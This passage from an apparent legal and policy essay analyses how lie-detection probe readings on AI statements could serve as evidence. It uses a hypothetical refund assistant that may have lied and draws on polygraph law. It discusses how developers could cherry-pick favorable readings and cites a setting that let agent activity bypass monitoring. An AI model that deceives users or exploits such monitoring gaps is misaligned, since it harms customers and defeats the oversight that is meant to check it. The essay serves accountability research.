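| Who must prove what | Chance of a lie 60% before the reading | 80% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: a lie is more likely than not | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
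| Customer: clear and convincing evidence of a lie | No reading needed | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Prosecutor: a lie beyond reasonable doubt | No reading needed | No reading needed | 0.59 |
| Developer: 95 percent confidence that it was not a lie | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The corrected 2025 probe on role-playing lies has a ratio of 0.27 for a negative reading. In an ordinary civil case, that would be enough for a developer that starts at 60 percent, but would narrowly fail for one that starts at 80 percent. It would fail everywhere in the bottom row, as would nearly every probe researchers have tested.

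Weak evidence matters most when the case is close. If the other evidence puts the chance of a lie at 55 percent, even a likelihood ratio of 0.70 lowers it to 46 percent and changes the outcome of an ordinary civil case. Keckler makes this point about the polygraph. When the other evidence is evenly balanced, any instrument that beats chance improves decisions on average, even if the judge overestimates its accuracy. The judge will be too confident but will still be right more often. The argument fails for lies on which probes do worse than chance, and published tests include several such cases. It also assumes that the developer would have disclosed an unfavorable reading.

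#### When the developer has to prove honest error

The burden of proof also determines which side benefits from the possibility that the system neither lied nor made an honest error. Suppose the evidence gives a 40 percent chance that the refund assistant lied, a 30 percent chance that it sincerely believed the refund had gone out, and a 30 percent chance that it was guessing. A customer who must prove a lie loses, and so does a developer that must prove honest error, because neither explanation is more than 50 percent likely.

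Now suppose the developer adds a negative reading from a probe that gives negative readings for 30 percent of lies and, to keep the arithmetic simple, for all honest errors and guesses. The chance of a lie falls to 0.12/0.72, or 17 percent, and the chances of an honest error and of a guess each rise to 0.30/0.72, or 42 percent. The developer now has a strong answer to the charge of lying, but it still hasn't shown that the model made an honest error. To meet the burden, it would need a belief reading from a well-tested probe, or evidence such as an ambiguous tool message that the assistant consistently misreads.

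It is reasonable for the customer to carry the initial burden, since she is making the accusation. But once she has shown that the statement was false and that the assistant had an incentive to make it, the developer should have to produce the log and explain the error, because nobody else can. This obligation to produce evidence is separate from the burden of proving the case, which could stay with her throughout. If the developer asks a regulator to let it keep the assistant in service, arguing that the model was only mistaken, it is fairer for the developer to carry the whole burden.

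In version B of the refund case, the favorable reading lowered the chance of a lie from 99 to 93 percent. A customer would still win under either civil standard. A prosecutor who had to reach 95 percent would win without the reading and lose with it, even though the reading, the probe and the lie are the same as in the civil case.

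## Handling selective disclosure of favorable readings

The customer in the refund case can't check whether the developer took other readings, or whether it would have published an unfavorable one. The developer could have run ten probes on the refund announcement and published only the result of the one that didn't flag it, and its statement would still be accurate.

### The best of several readings

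Suppose the assistant lied and the developer runs *k* probes, each of which detects a share *d* of such lies. If the probes err independently, all of them flag the lie with probability *d*ᵏ. The chance that the developer gets at least one negative reading is therefore

1 − *d*ᵏ

With *d* at 73.2 percent, the corrected detection rate of the 2025 lie probe on role-playing scenarios, that chance is 27 percent for one probe, 79 percent for five and 96 percent for ten. An honest mistake gives at least one negative reading with probability 1 − *f*ᵏ, where *f* is the false-positive rate. If the developer shows only its best result, the likelihood ratio is

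(1 − *d*ᵏ) / (1 − *f*ᵏ)

The table compares independent probes with probes that share a weakness, starting from even odds and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. For the second group, 76 percent of the possible lies are easy to detect, and each probe catches these 95 percent of the time. The rest are hard to detect, and each probe catches them 5 percent of the time. A single probe still detects about 73 percent of lies overall.

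| Probes run | Lies with at least one negative reading (independent probes) | Chance of a lie after the best reading | Lies with at least one negative reading (shared weakness) | Chance of a lie after the best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 21% | 27% | 21% |
| 2 | 46% | 32% | 31% | 24% |
| 5 | 79% | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 96% | 49% | 54% | 35% |

With ten independent probes, the published reading lowers the chance of a lie from 50 to 49 percent. The same formula applies to a developer that stops at its first negative reading. Unless the developer discloses how many probes it ran before that reading, the customer has to consider how many it would have been willing to run.

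When probes are correlated, a favorable reading loses less of its value with each probe added, because probes that miss the same lies give the developer fewer new chances to get one. If ten probes missed exactly the same lies, running all ten would be no more likely to produce a favorable result than running one. But the overlap also makes ten unanimous negative readings less convincing. A developer that calls its probes redundant when a critic suspects selective disclosure can't reasonably also present their agreement as independent evidence.

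These figures assume that the developer tries probes at random. A developer that knows a probe's weakness needs only one reading. The probe that caught 1 percent of denials of hazardous knowledge in Moustafa and colleagues' tests would clear 99 percent of such lies on the first try. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing the score can get a favorable reading from any probe by putting the threshold just above the score.

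Selection among disputes has a different effect. Suppose the developer runs one probe in each of 100 disputes, half of which involve lies, and publishes only the negative readings. It will publish about 63, including 13 for lies that the probe missed. That is 21 percent, the same as for a single reading in the table, so the selection doesn't make each published reading less reliable. But the public sees only favorable readings, while nearly all the statements in the 37 unpublished disputes were lies.

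### When silence gives the result away

A customer who knew that the developer had probed every disputed statement could infer a lie whenever the developer withheld a result. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the general argument, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. If a seller knows more than its buyers and can prove its product's quality at no cost, buyers will assume the worst about anything it withholds.

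To apply the argument to probes, suppose ten developers each have a probe reading of the chance that their model lied, and the readings are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent. Nobody can falsify a reading, and everyone knows that each developer has one. If all ten stay silent, customers assume the average, 50 percent, so the five developers with lower readings gain by publishing. The remaining five average 75 percent, so the developers at 55 and 65 percent publish too, followed by the one at 75 and then the one at 85. Only the developer at 95 percent has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer its reading from its silence.

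Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this reasoning fails when the audience doesn't know whether the silent party has any information. Suppose the example also includes ten developers that never ran a probe, and customers would otherwise give each of their models a 50 percent chance of having lied. If the developers at 65, 75, 85 and 95 percent also stay silent, customers who reason correctly put the chance of a lie at 59 percent for every silent developer. Those four therefore do better by saying nothing. The untested developers do worse, because customers suspect them of hiding a bad result.

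The outcome depends on how common testing is. If nine in ten developers had a reading, spread in the same way, only those with readings of 85 or 95 percent would withhold them, and the estimate for a silent developer would rise to 76 percent. A customer can therefore learn something from proof that the developer ran a probe, even if the developer withholds the result.

Such proof is rarely available. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers do not currently disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor. An overall figure would not show whether the activity in a particular case was monitored. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 percent of its traffic went unmonitored, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

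A developer that publishes one favorable reading has shown that it tested, but not that it ran no other probes. Even an honest developer can't easily prove that.

### The dispute over private polygraph tests

A defendant's lawyer can commission a polygraph test under attorney-client privilege, use the result if the client passes, and keep it secret if the client fails. Critics have long suspected that such tests are also easier to pass. In 1975, Orne argued that an examiner who wants more work from defense lawyers may be too ready to find their clients truthful. Others said that a guilty client has little fear of an examiner hired by his own lawyer, and that the polygraph misses more lies when the person tested is not afraid.

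Matte and Reuss (1990), in *Field Study of the "Friendly Polygraphist" Concept*, answered with case records. Of the cases they examined, 39 were tests for defense lawyers under privilege. The examiners scored 34 of these clients (87 percent) as deceptive, and later evidence confirmed those results. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that examiners routinely pass paying clients. But these figures don't give the miss rate, which depends on how many lying clients passed. A guilty client who passes has little reason to confess afterward, so studies that depend on confirmation can easily leave such cases out.

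Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, argues that the type of polygraph test examiners most often use in legal cases is biased against innocent people and easy for guilty ones to defeat with countermeasures, whoever pays for it. If he is right, privilege adds a further problem, because a guilty client can practice the countermeasures in private and let the lawyer disclose only the successful attempt.

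The records show how much privilege can hide, even if every examiner was honest. If the lawyers had used only helpful results, courts would have seen at most five of the 39 tests and none of the failures. Repeated testing makes selective disclosure more misleading. At the 59 percent detection rate in the Defense Department's polygraph analysis, a lying client who took three independent tests would have a 79 percent chance of passing at least one. Tests of the same person are probably not independent, so the real figure would be lower.

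New Mexico, unusual among American states in admitting polygraph results over the other side's objection, wrote a rule to address selective disclosure of favorable results. Judge Yohalem (2025) recounts its history in *State of New Mexico v. Jacoby Stevens*. The state's Supreme Court first allowed contested results in 1975. In 1983 it adopted Rule 11-707 in response to "complaints and serious problems" with polygraph testimony, and warned that it might abolish such testimony if the rule didn't help. It reviewed the science again in 2004 and kept the rule.

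Under Rule 11-707 of the New Mexico Rules of Evidence, a party that wants to use a polygraph test must give notice at least 30 days before trial, unless the court sets another time. The notice must include any report by the examiner, every chart and a recording of the entire examination. It must also list every other polygraph test the person took on the matter, with the examiners' names, the dates and the results. Before 2012 the list covered only earlier tests, so a party could leave out a failed test taken after the one it submitted. The court may also order the witness to take a second test given by the other side, and if the witness refuses, the first result becomes inadmissible.

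### Remedies for selective disclosure

#### Disclosing every reading

New Mexico's list is the closest legal model for disclosing readings of a disputed statement. For an AI system, the list should cover every score computed from the disputed reply or from a replay of it. Each entry should give the probe, layer, threshold and any follow-up question. A judge could then weigh all the readings together, and could give a reading full weight if it was the only one the developer took.

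A developer that tries one probe design on every layer of an 80-layer model would have 80 scores to list. It should also report how the same probes scored known lies and known mistakes, so that a judge can see how much the probes' errors overlap.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the list is complete, because the developer can take another reading without leaving any record outside the company. An automatic log of replays would help if outsiders could inspect it. Even a complete list doesn't reveal whether the developer chose a weak probe before taking its first reading.

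#### Naming the probe before the test

Before scoring the reply, the developer could commit to one probe, layer, threshold and follow-up question, and file that commitment with a court or regulator. The developer could then no longer adjust the method to suit the score.

After a complaint arrives, a developer can test probes on a nearly identical conversation, then formally name the one that gave the most favorable result. It has less room to do this if it names the probe when it launches the product and promises to publish the reading in every later dispute. But developers update their models, and a probe that worked in January may work badly by June. A developer could be allowed to change the probe as long as it announces the change before the disputes to which the new probe will apply.

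The developer could also name several probes, provided that it commits to a way of combining them. If it may show the best of the five readings from the probes with a shared weakness in the table, it can publish a favorable reading for 41 percent of lies. If it may claim a favorable result only when all five readings are negative, that figure falls to 19 percent. It could still claim a favorable result for about 95 percent of honest mistakes if each probe independently flags 1 percent of them.

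#### Notice and a part for the other side

A customer who received notice, unlike the prosecution in *Semrau*, could have her expert propose the follow-up question, choose comparison replies and check that the developer replays the right version of the model. In New Mexico, the prosecution may observe tests and conduct its own, according to the annotations to the state's criminal procedure rule *N.M. R. Crim. P. Dist. Ct. 5-502*.

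The second test suits AI models particularly well. A court could admit the developer's reading only if the customer's expert may run another probe on the same activations. New Mexico doesn't let anyone compel a witness to take a first test, but a model has no comparable right to refuse, and a second reading doesn't tire it or train it to pass.

Participation is expensive because an expert who can train and test a probe would cost far more than the 84 dollars the customer wants back. It is more realistic for a consumer group, a regulator or the lawyers in a class action, who could challenge the method once for thousands of customers.

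#### An independent examiner

An independent examiner, rather than the developer, would choose the probe and decide what to report. Charnock and colleagues propose a broader arrangement called embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access like that of its employees. The first took place in March 2026, when one METR evaluator spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. METR said that someone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice this.

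Such work takes time and money. AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000 in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who depend on a developer for future work may also soften their findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on the result. They also discuss rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a company they assessed.

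A developer can still select for favorable findings through its contract with an assessor. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may commission one-off assessments mainly when it expects good news. They also describe exit clauses that would let a developer block publication of the findings. In one version, the public would still learn that the assessment took place, along with its purpose and dates. This would remove the uncertainty in Dye's argument, because readers would know that findings existed and could treat the missing report as a bad sign. Charnock and colleagues fear that others might find the announcement alone reassuring, and they recommend guaranteed publication instead.

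#### Loss of confidentiality for related readings

A developer could have its lawyers commission the probes and claim that the results are privileged. Rule 502(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence partly addresses this in American federal courts. A party that intentionally discloses privileged material in a federal proceeding also gives up protection for undisclosed material on the same subject, if the two ought in fairness to be considered together. Once the developer has used the tenth reading, the nine flags on the refund announcement would seem to meet that test.

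Federal civil procedure does not fully prevent selective disclosure, however. An expert who will testify must disclose the facts and data he considered, but the rules generally protect the work of a consultant whom a party hired for the lawsuit and does not plan to call. The developer could have a consultant run ten probes and give the testifying expert only the best result. A customer with no access to the model could try to get the other results under an exception for exceptional circumstances in which the other side cannot practicably get the information elsewhere.

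A broad rule may expose lawyers' private preparation. A court could limit this by ordering disclosure of the scores and methods while keeping the lawyers' discussion of them confidential.

#### An adverse inference from missing readings

If a reading should exist but the developer can't produce it, a court might infer that it was unfavorable. That inference should be weaker the more often records disappear for innocent reasons. Suppose a developer probes every conversation with the 73.2 percent probe, hides every flag, and also loses 10 percent of the remaining records by accident. The record would be missing for 76 percent of lies and 11 percent of honest mistakes. A missing record would then raise the chance of a lie from 50 to 87 percent. If accidents destroyed half of the remaining records, a missing record would raise it only to 63 percent.

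Accidental losses of this size do happen. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of system resets and early terminations.

Courts are cautious about this remedy. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a court to presume that lost electronic information was unfavorable only if the information can't be restored or replaced and the party that lost it intended to deprive its opponent of it. If the developer still has the input and the model, an examiner can take the reading again, which is better than guessing what the old one was. An adverse inference is most useful when the developer has deleted the disputed version of the model, but it doesn't help with a reading that nobody took.

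### Trade secrets

Developers can object that full disclosure would expose valuable technology. A list of scores reveals little, but the activations, the probe's weights and the training records could be sensitive. Publishing a probe that a developer also uses for monitoring might help others evade it.

Other fields manage similar risks without letting the owner choose the evidence. Charnock and colleagues cite patent lawsuits, where experts inspect the other side's source code on secured computers, can't take copies, and are logged at every inspection. The customer's expert could examine a probe in the same way. For published reports, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting developers redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Charnock and colleagues would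 also have the evaluator state whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

A company could also disclose its readings to the government alone. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose this for tests of dangerous capabilities. They argue that a company should report how a model performs both with and without its safeguards, since either result alone can mislead, and should give approved government bodies the details that are too sensitive to publish. For probe readings, a regulator could hold the full list and publicly confirm how many readings it contains and how many were flags. A customer could then calculate what share of the readings were flags.

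The trade-secret objection therefore supports limiting who sees the evidence, but it doesn't justify letting the developer publish the favorable score while keeping the number of flags secret.

### The risk that developers stop probing

The stronger objection is that a developer that must hand over every unfavorable reading may decide not to take any. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about embedded assessments. As long as these are voluntary, they may expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks while protecting those that refuse. Probes are useful for research and monitoring, so a rule that made companies abandon them would leave everyone worse off.

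New Mexico's rule reduces this risk because the duty to disclose begins only when a party wants to use a result. The state can't discover a defendant's failed polygraph unless he gives notice that he intends to use polygraph evidence at trial. Under the same rule, a developer could probe its models freely and keep the readings confidential until it offered one in its defense.

*Stevens* shows the drawback of this. Police investigating a child's death had an FBI agent give the stepfather a polygraph test, and the agent concluded that he was not being truthful. The agent then questioned him, and his account of the injuries changed. FBI policy prohibited recording the test or releasing copies of the charts. The prosecution wanted to use only the later statements, but the trial court excluded them because the defense had not received the polygraph material. Yohalem reversed that decision, holding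 that Rule 11-707 doesn't require its special disclosures when nobody offers the polygraph result as evidence.

A developer could use flags to decide which complaints to settle quietly, and never disclose the flags. It could also publish a favorable reading on its website without triggering a disclosure rule written for trials. The duty to disclose should therefore begin when the developer publicly uses a reading to answer an accusation, whether in court or in a press release.

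A developer might also avoid probes so that it has nothing to disclose. If probing takes little effort and most competitors do it, a judge can ask why this developer didn't, though any inference against it will be weak while probes remain unreliable. A regulator could go further and require routine readings for products that handle customers' money. Routine readings also have an advantage as evidence, because the developer takes them before it knows which conversation it will have to defend.

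### Practice and law in October 2026

Developers have made few written promises on this subject. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. All twelve scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Anthropic scored 77 percent for the transparency of its evaluation results overall, so general secrecy doesn't explain the zeros. The scores measure what the policies promise, so they don't show that any company has suppressed a finding.

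Practice has changed somewhat since then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval, although METR didn't mark every place in the report where it removed supporting context. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues want these arrangements to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The assessments they propose would test whether a company's monitors work and whether its reported detection rates are accurate. An evaluator with that access could also inspect a log of probe readings, but Charnock and colleagues don't mention readings that a developer takes to defend itself.

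The new AI laws deal mainly with severe risks from the most powerful models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the thresholds for the laws' risk disclosures as 10²⁵ training operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. A smaller model used in a shop's AI assistant could therefore be exempt from both disclosure requirements.

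- *European Union*: companies that sign the AI Act's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and have qualified independent evaluators test their models.
- *California*: under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.
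- *Illinois*: SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules, which include publishing a framework.
- *New York*: the RAISE Act, which concerns safety plans and incident reports, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

None of the provisions that Charnock, Stelling and their colleagues describe requires a developer to keep or disclose its readings of a disputed statement. An auditor might get access to them indirectly if a developer's framework relied on probes as a safeguard. In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that promised in its framework to disclose every reading might therefore be fined for breaking that promise, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

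For now, the customer in the refund case would have to rely on ordinary evidence requests in the lawsuit, and a judge may have to weigh one reading without a list of all the readings taken. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the developer ran one probe or was prepared to run ten independent ones. If the AI lied, the developer would then get a reading it could publish 61 percent of the time, and that reading would lower the chance of a lie from 50 to 38 percent. If the developer could prove that it took only one reading, the chance would fall to 21 percent. An honest developer therefore has a reason to keep a log that outsiders can check.
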